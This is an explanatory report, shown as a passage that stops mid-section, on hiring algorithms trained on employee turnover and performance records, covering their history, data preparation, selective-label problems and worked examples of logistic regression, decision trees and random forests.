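# Hiring algorithms that learn from employee performance and turnover, and why their own programmers cannot fully explain them

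## What a learning hiring system is and where it came from

A learning hiring system is software that scores job applicants by a rule computed from an employer's past hires. The employer supplies records of those hires, including how well each one performed or how long they stayed. A program looks for patterns in the records that go with good outcomes and scores new applicants by those patterns. Retail chains and call centres were early users, because they hire thousands of hourly workers a year and lose many of them within months. Even programmers who know every line of such a system's code may be unable to say why a particular applicant scored badly.

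### One applicant, scored twice

An imaginary applicant for a warehouse job has fourteen months of experience, lives three kilometres from the site and has filled in a forty-item questionnaire. The employer's old program rejects her because it contains a line that amounts to "reject if under two years' experience". A person chose to check experience, set the limit at two years and typed the rule in. If she asks why she was rejected, anyone who can read that line can tell her, and can add that ten more months of experience would have changed the result.

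The employer's new program starts from a table of past hires and has no line about experience. The table has one row for each person the employer hired over the last few years, say 5,000 of them. Each row is a hire-level record, which joins what the employer knew about the person at application to what happened afterwards in the job. A *feature* is any one piece of the application information, such as months of experience or the answer to question 17. The programmer then picks a *training target*, the job outcome that the model has to predict. Here it is whether the person stayed more than 90 days.

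The next step is *training*. A general-purpose procedure makes predictions for the 5,000 past hires, compares them with what happened, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors. It repeats this until the improvements are too small to be useful. The result is the scoring rule, a function that takes an applicant's features and returns a number, the *score*. Our applicant gets 0.71, which the employer can read as an estimated 71 percent chance that she stays past 90 days.

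The programmer wrote the method that the computer used to work out the rule. Unicru's *Electronic employee selection systems and methods*, a patent that dates back to an August 2000 filing by a company that put application kiosks in shops, gives a small example. During training, the software calculates five weights for five answers on a job application. It then combines the answers and weights to predict something such as how long the person will stay. With only five weights, a patient reader could still see what the rule does, but working models can be far bigger.

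People still choose the records, the features and the target, and they set the *cut-off*, the score below which the employer drops an application. Our applicant would get an interview with a cut-off of 0.60 but not with one of 0.75. Moving the cut-off changes how many applicants get through but not their ranking, which comes from the learned rule.

### What else goes by the name of "hiring algorithm"

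Surveys and news stories group very different software as hiring algorithms. Whether anyone can explain a score depends on where the scoring rule came from.

Some of it consists of written rules, like the two-year limit. Such rules can be dumb, but a person can read them. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a study of hiring technology for the research and advocacy group Upturn, describes "knockout questions", which are lists of set questions or keywords that applicant tracking systems (employers' databases of applications) use to screen people out. Even a chatbot can use written rules. Mya, one of the products in the study, chatted with jobseekers in ordinary language but checked their answers against requirements that the employer had fixed beforehand.

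In a test with a fixed scoring key, someone, often a psychologist, decides in advance what each answer is worth. *Networked Employment Discrimination* (Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd, 2014) gives the example of a question about whether it is ever okay to steal. An applicant who thinks about circumstances and picks "disagree" over "strongly disagree" may lose points for integrity. The key may rest on decades of research, and the employer may later check that high scorers work out better. Checking a key against outcomes differs from computing it from them, because a person can still explain why "disagree" loses points.

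Outcome-trained models, the subject of this report, remove that person. They learn their scoring rule from records of individual hires, with later performance or turnover as the outcome to predict. This broke with older practice. Unicru wrote in its patent that its software could use a relationship "without regard to whether the psychologist would predict such a relationship". The patent also contrasts neural networks (models made of many simple connected units whose weights come from training) with "expert systems", in which programmers write down what human experts know.

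Other models that learn from data are easily confused with learning hiring systems, because the mathematics may be the same and only the target differs. Ideal, a résumé screener that Rieke and Bogen describe, graded applicants from A to D based on the employer's earlier screening and hiring decisions. A model like that learns which applicants recruiters liked, without considering whether those people turned out to be good at the job. A general language model, trained on huge amounts of text, can compare a résumé with a job advertisement without having seen any of the employer's personnel records. A model can also learn from turnover without being a hiring system. Visier, described in MIT Technology Review's *Hired and Fired by Algorithm*, predicts which current employees are likely to quit within three months.

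Models built on current staff are harder to classify. Koru used a questionnaire and Pymetrics used short computer games to assess a client's existing employees, and both then looked for the traits that set the top performers apart. These models use real performance data, but their features describe people who already had the job when they were assessed, and they leave out anyone who had already quit. A hire-level record contains answers given before the job started, as every future applicant's will be. This difference matters enough that current-staff models need their own label.

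### From shop kiosks to language models

Learning hiring systems began with keyed tests taken on a screen. In *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2004) followed a national retail firm with 1,363 stores. Its hiring had been informal. Applicants filled in a short paper form, and the store manager phoned them if there was a vacancy. Between June 1999 and June 2000 the firm installed Unicru's kiosks, where applicants answered a 100-item personality test that took about twenty minutes. The manager then received a report by web, email or fax with the applicant's percentile rank and a colour, which was red for the lowest quarter of scores, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half. Managers could still choose whom to hire, but the firm strongly discouraged them from hiring applicants rated red, and fewer than 1 percent of hires came from that group.

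The test measured traits that industrial psychologists already considered good predictors, and Autor and Scarborough point out that the firm could have given an identical one on paper. But the kiosk collected answers electronically, so software could join them to whatever the employer recorded later. Unicru's patent describes a system that uses payroll records for this, because exit interviews are patchy. When a name drops off the payroll, the system treats the person as having left, and the model is trained to predict the time between the hire date and that date. Questions that turn out to predict nothing are removed from the application form, new ones are added, and the next model is trained on the new answers.

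ERE, a recruiting trade publication, reviewed the system a few years into the 2000s and described the joined-up row as a "closed-loop employee record". Unicru then held 14.8 million applications and 1.7 million complete employee histories, or about one history for every nine applications. The reviewers thought the practice would become commonplace but called it "still quite rare in the market". Kronos, a company that took over Unicru, kept going in the same direction. Scarborough, Chambless and Thissen-Roe (2008), in *Employee selection via multiple neural networks*, patented an arrangement in which applicants pass through several networks in turn and the survivors get a recommendation. (The first inventor is the David Scarborough of the retail study, who was therefore hardly a disinterested observer of kiosks.)

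About a decade after the kiosks, the same idea came back under new names, "workforce science" and "people analytics". MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013) reported on Xerox, which employed 54,000 customer service agents and expected to replace 20,000 of them that year. Training cost so much that Xerox lost money on anyone who left within six months. It hired Evolv, a San Francisco start-up, whose half-hour online test compared applicants with a profile drawn from the job records of many similar workers. Some of the patterns in the data were strange. Past call-centre experience was a poor predictor, and creative people did well if they weren't too inquisitive. Applicants gained from belonging to one social network but were marked down for belonging to many. During the pilot Xerox still hired some people against the software's recommendation, but by 2013 it had stopped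 looking at the résumés of anyone who scored red.

The method is meant to find predictors that no psychologist would have put in a scoring key, such as the social-network item. That also worried people. Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd wrote an early account of what might go wrong in October 2014 for Data & Society, a research institute in New York. They cited an Evolv analysis of 3 million data points on 30,000 employees, which found that employees who had installed a newer browser such as Chrome or Firefox stayed 15 percent longer than those who used the one that came with the computer. The three researchers argued that an algorithm could pick up correlations between such traits and race or sex without its designer intending it, and that a rejected applicant would have no way to find out.

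Builders could still intervene by hand. Technology Review had listed a short commute among the things that counted in an applicant's favour in Xerox's data. According to the 2014 paper, Evolv kept commuting distance out of its hiring algorithms because it might count against people from poorer areas. This kind of intervention works when someone has noticed the feature and knows what it stands for.

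The paper groups keyword filters, honesty tests, social media checks and Evolv's models together as "scoring", although they work differently. The obscurity it criticizes mostly affected applicants, because vendors treated their calculations as trade secrets and outsiders couldn't examine them. Full disclosure wouldn't settle whether the vendors themselves could have explained a score.

Games and video came next. A December 2013 radio programme on data-driven hiring (Ashbrook, 2013) featured Xerox's head of recruiting and the founder of Knack, a start-up that used games to assess people's potential. By April 2019, when Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) reviewed assessment vendors' websites for *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, games and recorded video were ordinary products. Pymetrics advertised "millions of data points" per candidate, too many for a person to look over one by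 one, as they could with forty questionnaire answers.

Since then, attention has moved to text. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes modern résumé screening as using variants of BERT, an early language model, and related networks to process roughly one résumé per second. It places retention prediction after the hire, as a tool for managing staff. KANZHUN, a Chinese recruitment company, has its own language model for recruiting. Such systems could still be trained on outcomes, with a language model turning résumés into features and a second model learning from turnover which features matter. But a screener that only matches résumés to job descriptions doesn't learn from what happens to people after they are hired.

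### How common outcome-trained systems are

Nobody has a good count of how many employers use hiring systems that learn from employee outcomes. The figure people tend to cite comes from an industry survey in which 55 percent of US human resources leaders said they used predictive algorithms in hiring. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* cites that survey. Those algorithms could be résumé matchers, models of recruiters' past choices or models trained on employee outcomes, and the figure doesn't separate them. A survey of German companies, *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), is a little more useful because its questions cover types of tool. Over 20 percent of respondents said their departments used no AI. Those who knew of predictive machine learning in personnel work generally saw its use as limited, while language models were becoming more common.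 But "predictive" in that survey covers workforce planning and many other uses besides choosing applicants.

Counting vendors gives a better idea of how common these systems are. Raghavan and colleagues started with 322 recruiting companies, mostly from a list of well-funded start-ups, and narrowed them to 19 that sold algorithmic assessments and disclosed enough to classify. Eight of the 19 built their assessments on data about a client's past and current employees, and generally let the client choose what to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. That is a substantial share, but the count relies on what companies said on their websites in 2019, mixes current-staff models with models built on hire-level records, and doesn't show how many applicants each product scored. Most of the vendors had 50 employees or fewer.

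By contrast, *Decision Traces* (2026), a study of hiring data for insurance agents, says that commercial platforms such as Eightfold AI, Phenom People and HireVue typically analyse résumés or interviews without connecting them to later performance. That's probably too broad. HireVue is one of the eight vendors that Raghavan and colleagues found building on client employee data, so either its practice changed or the generalisation leaves out part of its business. *Decision Traces* also presents joining such data as its own contribution, which is some reason to portray the gap as wide.

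*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no public survey can fully reconstruct a working recruitment system because the training data and experiments are confidential. Regulators can see more. The UK Information Commissioner's Office audited recruitment AI providers and issued almost 300 recommendations, but these dealt with matters such as inferred ethnicity and excessive data collection. The office did not set out to tally what the systems were trained to predict.

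At least one hiring platform still collects the data needed to train a hiring system on employee outcomes. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) uses records from a digital platform in Mexico whose clients recruit warehouse workers, truck drivers and shop staff. When a client joins, the platform collects applicants' assessment answers and data on later attrition before the client starts using the assessment to screen applicants. The researchers use these hire-level records, which are in nearly the form Unicru described, to estimate a separate retention model for each firm.

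The jobs are also similar, because a system needs records of many employees to learn from. ERE reported that most of Unicru's clients hired thousands of people a year and that some of Unicru's statistical methods needed samples of that size. An employer that fills forty jobs a year has very little data to train a system on unless a vendor pools its records with those of other firms. Scoring trained on employee outcomes is therefore most likely where employers hire many people and turnover is high, whatever its share of "AI in hiring" overall.

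## How employee records become the thing to be predicted

Someone has to build the warehouse employer's table of 5,000 past hires. Applications are in one computer system and payroll is in another, and neither system records who was a good hire. Whoever builds the table has to join the records, define a good hire and decide how long to wait before judging one. Much of this work is clerical, but it happens before any training starts and limits what the model can learn.

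### Joining the records

Joining applicant records to payroll records requires an identifier that both systems share. Applicant tracking systems give each candidate a number, and payroll software often gives the new employee a different one. If nobody copied the first number into the payroll system, the builder has to match on names and dates of birth, and people who change their name when they marry, apply twice or come back after a year end up missing or duplicated. The missing people are rarely a random sample. Matching on surnames, for instance, tends to lose more women than men.

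The builder also has to record each feature as it stood on the day of application. Suppose the distance from home to the warehouse comes from the payroll address, which employees update when they move. Some people who stay in a job for years move closer to it, so the model would associate living nearby with staying, even though some of those employees lived farther away when they applied. This problem, in which information from after the hire gets into the features, is called leakage. It makes the model look more accurate on old records than it will be on new applicants.

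The insurance study *Decision Traces* describes a join of this sort at one large American carrier, covering 10,765 sales agents who started between 2022 and 2025. It uses the candidate number from the applicant tracking system to link 8,181 different skills that software had extracted from the agents' profiles, sales results from the personnel system, and scores from behavioural assessments. Its only author, Saad Bin Shafiq, founded and runs AI Synapse, the company that built the behavioural scoring, so he has a financial interest in the results. He declares this interest and reports several results that are unfavourable to his product. No ethics board reviewed the study, and outsiders can't check the data because they are confidential.

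The carrier's records had large gaps. They lacked termination dates, and they included premium income for the year only for agents who were still selling when the carrier exported the data. As a result, 60 percent of the successful agents from before 2025 have zero income in the data, and a model trained on that column would treat people who sold well and then left as people who had sold nothing. AI Synapse may also have introduced leakage again by training the model that scored the 2022–2024 hires partly on those same people's outcomes.

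Each extra source of data leaves fewer employees in the table. Only 442 of the agents had taken a commercial personality test, and 229 of those met the study's conditions for judging the outcome. Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues (2019) had the same problem when they studied teacher hiring in Minneapolis for *Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History into Predictors of Performance*. They started with 16,071 job applications and followed the people the school district hired. They had 2,225 observations for turnover but only 866 for value-added, an estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores.

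### Deciding how long to wait

Four invented hires from the warehouse show what the builder has to work with on the day the employer draws the data.

| Hire | Days in the job | How it ended | Items picked per hour | Supervisor's rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 400 | Still there | 62 | 4 |
| Omar | 75 | Quit for better pay | 110 | 5 |
| Pete | 210 | Dismissed for absence | 95 | 2 |
| Lin | 40 | Still there | 88 | None yet |

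If the training target is staying more than 90 days, Lin has no value for it yet. It is safer to drop everyone hired in the last 90 days, including those who have already left, than to drop only the people whose outcome is unknown. Suppose the employer hired 300 people in that period and 60 have left. Dropping only the other 240 would mean that every recent hire in the data had left within 90 days. If the employer had just started advertising on a new job board, the model would learn to associate that board with people who quit.

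That wastes some information, because the employer knows that Lin has lasted at least 40 days. Statisticians call a record like hers *censored* because her full stay is longer than the part observed so far. Survival models, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, can use such records. They estimate the risk of leaving at each point among the people still in the job, so Lin counts towards the estimates for her first 40 days but not for later ones. The Minneapolis researchers modelled teacher turnover as a risk of this kind.

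The main outcome in the insurance study was whether new agents reached a sales threshold set by the carrier, and Shafiq had to choose how long to wait for them to reach it. Nine in ten of the agents who reached the threshold did so within 122 days, so he used that as the wait. He excluded 403 people who had neither served that long nor reached the threshold, but kept recent hires who had already reached it. This is the reverse of the job-board mistake, because the newest hires are counted only if they succeeded. All 403 were in the 2025 group, so excluding them could only raise that group's success rate. The rate was still only 21.1 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for agents who started in 2022.

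A longer window makes the outcome more meaningful but the data older. With a one-year target, the newest usable records describe people who started a year ago, perhaps under a different manager or at a different wage. But a window can also be too short. At Xerox, agents had to stay six months to repay their training, so a 90-day target would have counted some agents who lost the company money as good hires.

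### Choosing what counts as a good hire

If the target is "stayed more than 90 days", Ruth and Pete are successes and Omar is a failure, although he was the fastest picker of the four and the supervisor's favourite. If the employer switches to output, Omar becomes the best hire and Ruth the worst. If it only wants to avoid dismissals, Pete is the one bad hire. The model would favour different applicants in each case, even though the four employees' applications are the same.

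Supervisor ratings come closest to what an employer wants to know, because a supervisor can notice things that no system logs, such as whether someone helps new colleagues. They also include the supervisor's errors. Cappelli warns in *Harnessing the Transparency of Hiring Algorithms*, a column for a personnel magazine, that measures of past performance often contain bias against women and minorities. If a supervisor rates women half a point too low, a model that predicts his ratings perfectly will do the same. Checking the model's scores against his ratings won't reveal the bias, and collecting more of his ratings won't remove it.

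Output figures remove the supervisor's opinion, but they reflect the circumstances of the job as well as the person. A night-shift worker who handles bulky goods will pick fewer items per hour. In the insurance data, 36 to 38 percent of agents who started in the first quarter of a year reached the sales threshold, compared with 24 to 29 percent of those who started in the third. Agents in the same office also share a manager and a local market, and Shafiq concedes that his analysis does not adjust for this.

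Dismissals are rare, so the model has few examples to learn from. If the warehouse fired 2 percent of its 5,000 hires, the model has 100 dismissals to learn from, and a program that predicts that nobody will be fired is right 98 percent of the time. The records are also unreliable, because people who expect to be fired often resign first, and some managers fire workers for lateness that others ignore.

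*Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (2017) models only resignations, excluding dismissals and retirements, because resignations depend on the employee. This is sensible, but resignations also depend on who else is hiring. Omar left because another employer paid more, and the people who get better offers are often the ones their employer most wants to keep.

Staying is ambiguous for the same reason. Ruth may like the work, or she may have nowhere else to go. According to *Learning about Markets from Models*, moves to better jobs are rare in Mexico's labour market, so a worker there might stay past 90 days in a job that suits her badly. Both kinds of staying appear as "yes" in the column. A model trained on that column may favour people with few options, even if nobody intends it.

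The Minneapolis study gives some idea of how much the target matters, because it tried several on the same teachers. Sajjadiani and colleagues compared the hires that each model would have recommended with the hires it would have passed over. When they selected on predicted value-added, the recommended teachers were 0.22 standard deviations better on value-added. They also got higher marks from expert observers and from pupils, and stayed about half a year longer. When they selected on predicted retention, the recommended teachers stayed three and a half years longer and the value-added advantage shrank to 0.14. Observers and pupils now rated them *lower* than the teachers the model would have passed over. Individual features switched sides as well. Teachers with an advanced degree did better with the observers but had a higher estimated risk of leaving, so the same line on a résumé could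 help an applicant under one target and hurt her under the other. (These figures come from slides of January 2019, which predate the journal article.)

Machine learning, as Cappelli puts it, starts from a goal rather than a hypothesis. The goal has to be something the employer has recorded, so the available records often determine what the algorithm predicts. Employers have payroll dates for everyone but may have careful performance reviews for only a few hundred people. Retention can therefore become the target because its data is complete, whether or not it's what the employer cares about most.

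People can also change the measure of success after seeing the results. Shafiq's behavioural score did little to predict which agents would reach the sales threshold. Its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen agent who reached the threshold above one who didn't, was 0.518 for the earlier hires and 0.57 for those 2025 hires who had a score during the hiring process. Guessing would give 0.5. *Decision Traces* then argues that the score is useful for showing how much an agent gains from a fast start. Each day saved in reaching the threshold was associated with $114 more in annual premium for high scorers and $41 more for low scorers. That may be right, but the high-scoring group had only 71 agents, and a vendor who can choose the measure afterwards has a good chance of finding one that favours his product.

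### The applicants nobody hired

An employer can measure even a well-chosen target only for the people it hired. Better record-keeping won't fix this problem, known as *selective labels*, because the other applicants never worked there and so have no performance or turnover to record.

A hypothetical employer has 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom have a gap in their employment history. The hiring managers distrust gaps, so they hire only 10 of the 200, all of them exceptional in some way that impressed a manager but that no one entered in the database. Eight of the 10 stay past 90 days. The managers also hire 190 of the 800 applicants without a gap, and about 55 percent of those stay that long. A model trained only on the records of these 200 hires learns to treat a gap as a sign that an applicant will stay.

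Nobody knows what the other 190 applicants with gaps would have done. The share of the whole group who would have stayed could be anywhere from 4 percent (8 out of 200), if all 190 would have left, to 99 percent, if they would all have stayed. If 40 percent of the 190 would have stayed, the rate for the group is 42 percent, and the model has the direction of the effect wrong for the kind of person who will apply next year.

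The small sample is part of the problem. Even if people with gaps were no different from anyone else, eight or more out of ten would stay about one time in ten by chance. But a bigger employer with a thousand exceptional hires would get the same wrong answer with more confidence, because the way managers chose those hires misleads the model, and adding more records doesn't correct that.

In this example the employer would probably correct the mistake. It would follow the model, hire ordinary applicants with gaps, see more of them leave and retrain the model. The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the ten had been hired as favours to managers' relatives and only three had stayed. The model would give applicants with gaps lower scores, and the employer would stop hiring them and so get no new records showing that the model was wrong.

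The main result of *Decision Traces* may be partly due to the same problem. Shafiq tested whether 3,597 of the skills listed in the agents' profiles predicted reaching the sales threshold. With that many tests, about 180 would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level, so he applied a much stricter standard. No skill predicted success, and 30 predicted failure. Agents with insurance experience, which the carrier's recruiters had used as a filter for years, also did worse, with 28.0 percent reaching the threshold compared with 33.7 percent of those without it.

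Experienced agents may bring habits that don't transfer, as Shafiq suggests, but the way recruiters chose agents could also affect the result. Everyone in the data got the job, and only about a fifth of them had insurance experience on their profiles. If recruiters were demanding it, many of the others must have been hired for some other strength, like the ten people with gaps. The carrier can conclude that the filter would have excluded some good agents, but not that inexperienced applicants in general sell more insurance. The keyword result deserves the same caution Shafiq applies to his own score, whose weak showing in 2025 he attributes partly to managers having turned low scorers away.

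Researchers can reduce the damage in a few ways. The employer can collect outcomes before it starts using the tool, as the three Mexican firms did for 8,119 applications. The model then has no influence on which applicants' outcomes it is trained on, although the firms' ordinary hiring process still does. Sajjadiani and colleagues used a statistical correction based on chance differences in competition. A teacher who applies when rivals are few or weak is more likely to get the job, for reasons unrelated to how well she teaches. Comparing teachers hired against weak competition with those hired against strong competition gives some information about applicants who just missed out. The correction works only if the competition affects who gets hired but not how they later perform.

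### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

The more direct remedy is to choose some people because their prospects are uncertain. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. The firm's recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on the résumé alone, and nine in ten interviews still didn't lead to a hire.

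The study's models mainly predict whether the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed her. Being hired includes accepting the offer, but it doesn't measure how well the person did in the job. The researchers would have liked performance data, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had job ratings.

Li and colleagues trained only on people whom the firm had interviewed. They note that some vendors instead predict the recruiter's decision to interview, while others mark everyone who wasn't interviewed as not hired. Both methods fill in the missing outcomes for people who weren't interviewed by assuming that the recruiter was right.

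The study compares two models. The ordinary one predicts each applicant's chance of being hired and picks the highest. The exploring one adds a bonus for being unusual:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × B, where B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the applicant's list of features in numerical form, x̄ is the average list, and V records how much the features vary across the training data. The bonus B is large for someone whose features are far from the average, especially on features that vary little in the training data. V is a sum over everyone in the training data, so it grows as people are added, and the bonus shrinks as the data include more people similar to the applicant. An applicant with an unusual résumé and a modest predicted chance can therefore rank above a more typical applicant with a higher predicted chance, until the data include enough similar people.

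Both models then processed 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019 in rounds of 100. After each round, the researchers added the new outcomes and retrained the models.

| Who picks the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic candidates made up about 13 percent of applicants. The exploring model picked more of them, partly because the data included few of them and partly because their other features were also less common. It produced slightly fewer hires than the ordinary model. By the end of the period the two models were about equal, though the estimates over time are noisy.

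The 32 and 27 percent are estimates, since the firm never interviewed most of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues weighted the applicants who were interviewed to represent similar applicants who weren't. If applicants with a certain kind of résumé had a one-in-twenty chance of an interview, each one interviewed counts as twenty. This method fails if recruiters used information that isn't in the data, as the managers with the ten exceptional applicants did. However, the firm assigned résumés to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If screeners could spot quality that the data missed, the strict ones' picks should have done better at interview, but they didn't.

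Selective labels also limited the learning, because the models could add an outcome only if the firm had actually interviewed the applicant. In the paper's example, a model selects 50 theatre majors to interview, but the firm interviewed only five of them. If those five were unusually good, the model overestimates theatre majors and keeps selecting them. In a live trial, the firm would have interviewed all 50, and the model would have learned from every outcome.

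There is little evidence on whether the people the firm would hire turn out to be good employees. Among 180 hires with usable ratings, those who scored highly on a model of the recruiters' choices were less likely to get the top rating. Scores from the two main models were positively related to top ratings, but too weakly to distinguish from chance.

Li and colleagues found no company that used exploration in hiring. Adapting it to retention would also take more time and resources than their study implies. Interviewing a candidate whose outcome is hard to predict takes a few hours of staff time, but hiring that person fills a job for as long as they stay, and the warehouse would wait 90 days for each new row in its table.

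## How the system learns a scoring rule that nobody writes

The warehouse employer can start training once its table of past hires is finished. The programmer supplies the table and also chooses a *model family* and a *loss*. The model family is the general form that the scoring rule must take, such as a weighted sum or a series of yes/no branches. The loss is a formula that measures how wrong a rule's predictions are as a single number. The computer then searches the family for a rule with a low loss on the past hires.

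People use the word "algorithm" for both the search and the rule it produces, which causes a lot of confusion. Cappelli uses it for the rule, which he describes as "what you get at the end of that process". Often the programmer hasn't written the search either, because free software packages already contain it.

### Adjusting weights to reduce the error

Logistic regression is the simplest family in common use for yes/no outcomes. It gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

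p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here x₁ to xₖ are the person's features, b₁ to bₖ are the weights of those features, b₀ is a starting value that applies to everyone, and p is the predicted chance that the person stays. A total of 0 gives a p of 50 percent, 1 gives 73 percent and −1 gives 27 percent.

The usual loss for one past hire is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the person stayed and 0 if she left. Suppose she stayed. A prediction of 90 percent then costs 0.11, a prediction of 50 percent costs 0.69 and a prediction of 10 percent costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are the most expensive. Training looks for the weights with the lowest total loss over all the past hires. Statisticians know this as maximum likelihood, because the same weights make the recorded outcomes as probable as the formula allows.

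A simple version of the search starts with every weight at zero, which gives everyone a 50 percent chance of staying. For each yes/no feature, the computer takes the hires who have it and compares the number predicted to stay with the number who did. It lowers the feature's weight a little if the prediction is too high and raises it if the prediction is too low. Then it recalculates all the predictions and repeats the process until no small change to the weights reduces the loss. In logistic regression, the loss at that point is the lowest possible, so two programmers with the same data and features should end up with the same predictions.

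### Eighty hires and two answers

A hypothetical employer has 80 past hires who each answered two yes/no questions, A and B. Twenty people gave each of the four combinations of answers, and 40 of the 80 stayed past 90 days.

| Answered yes to | Stayed, out of 20 | Logistic regression predicts | Decision tree predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 55% | 80% |
| B only | 6 | 55% | 30% |
| A only | 4 | 45% | 20% |
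| Both | 14 | 45% | 70% |

Logistic regression starts by predicting a 50 percent chance of staying for everyone. At that rate, 20 of the 40 people who said yes to A would stay, but only 18 did, so the weight on A goes down. Of the 40 who said yes to B, exactly 20 stayed, as predicted, so the weight on B never moves in this data. The search ends with a starting value of 0.20, a weight of −0.40 on A and a weight of zero on B. The average loss has dropped only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.688.

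The AUC is just as poor, at 0.55. Pairing each of the 40 stayers with each of the 40 leavers gives 1,600 pairs. The model ranks the stayer higher in 484 of them and scores the two equally in 792. Counting each tie as half gives 880 out of 1,600.

But B matters a great deal. Among people who said yes to A, 70 percent of those who said yes to B are likely to stay, compared with 20 percent of those who said no. Among people who said no to A, the figures are 30 percent for a yes to B and 80 percent for a no. This is an *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Plain logistic regression is additive, meaning that each feature has one weight for everybody, so B's opposite effects cancel out.

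The programmer could fix this by hand by adding a third feature that equals 1 only when both answers are yes. Logistic regression would then reproduce all four percentages exactly. But she would have to think of that feature first, and a 42-item questionnaire has 861 pairs of questions and 11,480 groups of three.

A decision tree looks for such combinations without anyone suggesting them. It divides the hires into two groups by one feature, then divides each of those groups again. To choose a split, it needs a measure of how mixed a group is, and a common one is *Gini impurity*:

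impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is now the share of the group that stayed. A group in which everyone stayed, or everyone left, has an impurity of 0. A group with half of each has 0.5, the maximum. The computer tries every available split, averages the impurity of the two resulting groups (counting larger groups for more) and keeps the split that reduces it most.

The 80 hires start with an impurity of 0.5. Splitting them on B produces two groups that are still half stayers, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Splitting on A produces groups with 55 and 45 percent stayers and an impurity of 0.495. That gain is tiny, but it's the best available, so the tree splits on A. Splitting both new groups on B then divides the first into groups with 80 and 30 percent stayers and the second into groups with 20 and 70 percent, and the average impurity falls to 0.37. The split on B, which gained nothing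 at the first step, now reduces impurity 25 times as much as the split on A did. The finished tree predicts the four percentages in the table, and its AUC is 0.775.

The programmer wrote instructions for measuring impurity and choosing splits, and the same instructions would work on data about loan defaults or poisonous mushrooms. Nobody wrote the rule "B is good only together with A", which came from 80 rows of data. The rule is easy to read off afterwards here because there are only four groups.

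The search can also miss patterns. In this example, it considers only the immediate gain from each split, so if the programmer had required a gain of at least 0.01, it would have stopped before splitting on A and never found the interaction.

### From one tree to a forest

With more features, a tree can keep splitting until each group contains a single person. It then predicts nearly every past hire correctly, even the woman who left because her father fell ill, which nobody could have foreseen from her answers on the form. This is called overfitting, and it is why a model's accuracy on its own training data means very little. The 0.775 above has the same weakness, because the tree calculated its percentages from those same 80 people.

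A random forest reduces the problem by growing many trees on slightly different data. For each tree, the computer draws a new sample of hires from the table, putting each person back before it draws the next. Some people appear two or three times in a sample, and more than a third don't appear at all. At each split, the computer considers only a few features picked at random. The forest's score is the average of the scores from all the trees. Averaging mostly removes patterns that depend on one or two unusual people, because those patterns differ from tree to tree, and keeps patterns that appear in most of the samples.

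The random choice of features has another benefit. Suppose a tree grown on the 80 hires has only B available for its first split. That split gains nothing, but the tree can then split on A and arrive at the same four groups. Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018), in *Random forest versus logistic regression*, point out that restricting the choice lets trees use features with small effects that stronger ones would otherwise crowd out.

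Flexible models can be less accurate than simple ones when the true pattern is simple. Levy and O'Malley (2020), in *Don't dismiss logistic regression*, simulated data in which the chance of the outcome rose steadily with one feature. Logistic regression classified 90.7 percent of held-out cases correctly. A single tree and a forest each classified 74.6 percent correctly, because they had to approximate a smooth slope with a series of steps. When the outcome instead occurred mainly in two separate bands of the feature, the tree and the forest were correct in 94.8 percent of cases and logistic regression in 74.8 percent.

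The forest usually predicts better on real data, but not by much. Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix compared the two methods on 243 public datasets. The forest had the higher AUC on 72 percent of them, and its average advantage was 0.041.

### Three employers in Mexico

The best public comparison on hire-level records is much more lopsided. It comes from *Learning about Markets from Models*, a November 2026 working paper by Hossein Alidaee, Tarun Khanna and Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School. They used the 8,119 records from three large employers that were clients of the Mexican platform.

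Each person answered 42 questions on a scale from 1 to 5 through a WhatsApp chatbot, with six questions on each of seven traits, such as emotional control, rule adherence and safety at work. The real wording is confidential, but a typical statement would be "I cannot leave a task unfinished." The models received the 42 answers and a composite score for each trait, which is the sum of its six answers. They didn't receive age, gender or education, although the platform had this information. The platform held no work histories.

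The training target was whether the person was still employed after 90 days, and each firm had its own models.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Consumer goods, from warehouse to delivery | Coffee shops | Clothing and other soft goods |
| Hires | 1,682 | 3,123 | 3,314 |
| Stayed more than 90 days | 35.8% | 66.1% | 41.2% |
| AUC of logistic regression | 0.558 | 0.534 | 0.576 |
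| AUC of random forest | 0.858 | 0.892 | 0.916 |

Logistic regression did little better than guessing. Using the same answers, the forests ranked the person who stayed above the person who left in about nine out of ten pairs.

The researchers trained these models themselves on the underlying data, because the platform didn't give them its deployed models or their scores. The models that employers use may be better or worse.

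To get the figures in the table, the researchers divided each firm's hires into three parts, or *folds*. They trained a model on two folds, tested it on the third, and repeated this until each fold had served as the test. With this method, called cross-validation, a forest is always tested on people it was not trained on, so memorising the record of the woman whose father fell ill does not raise its score.

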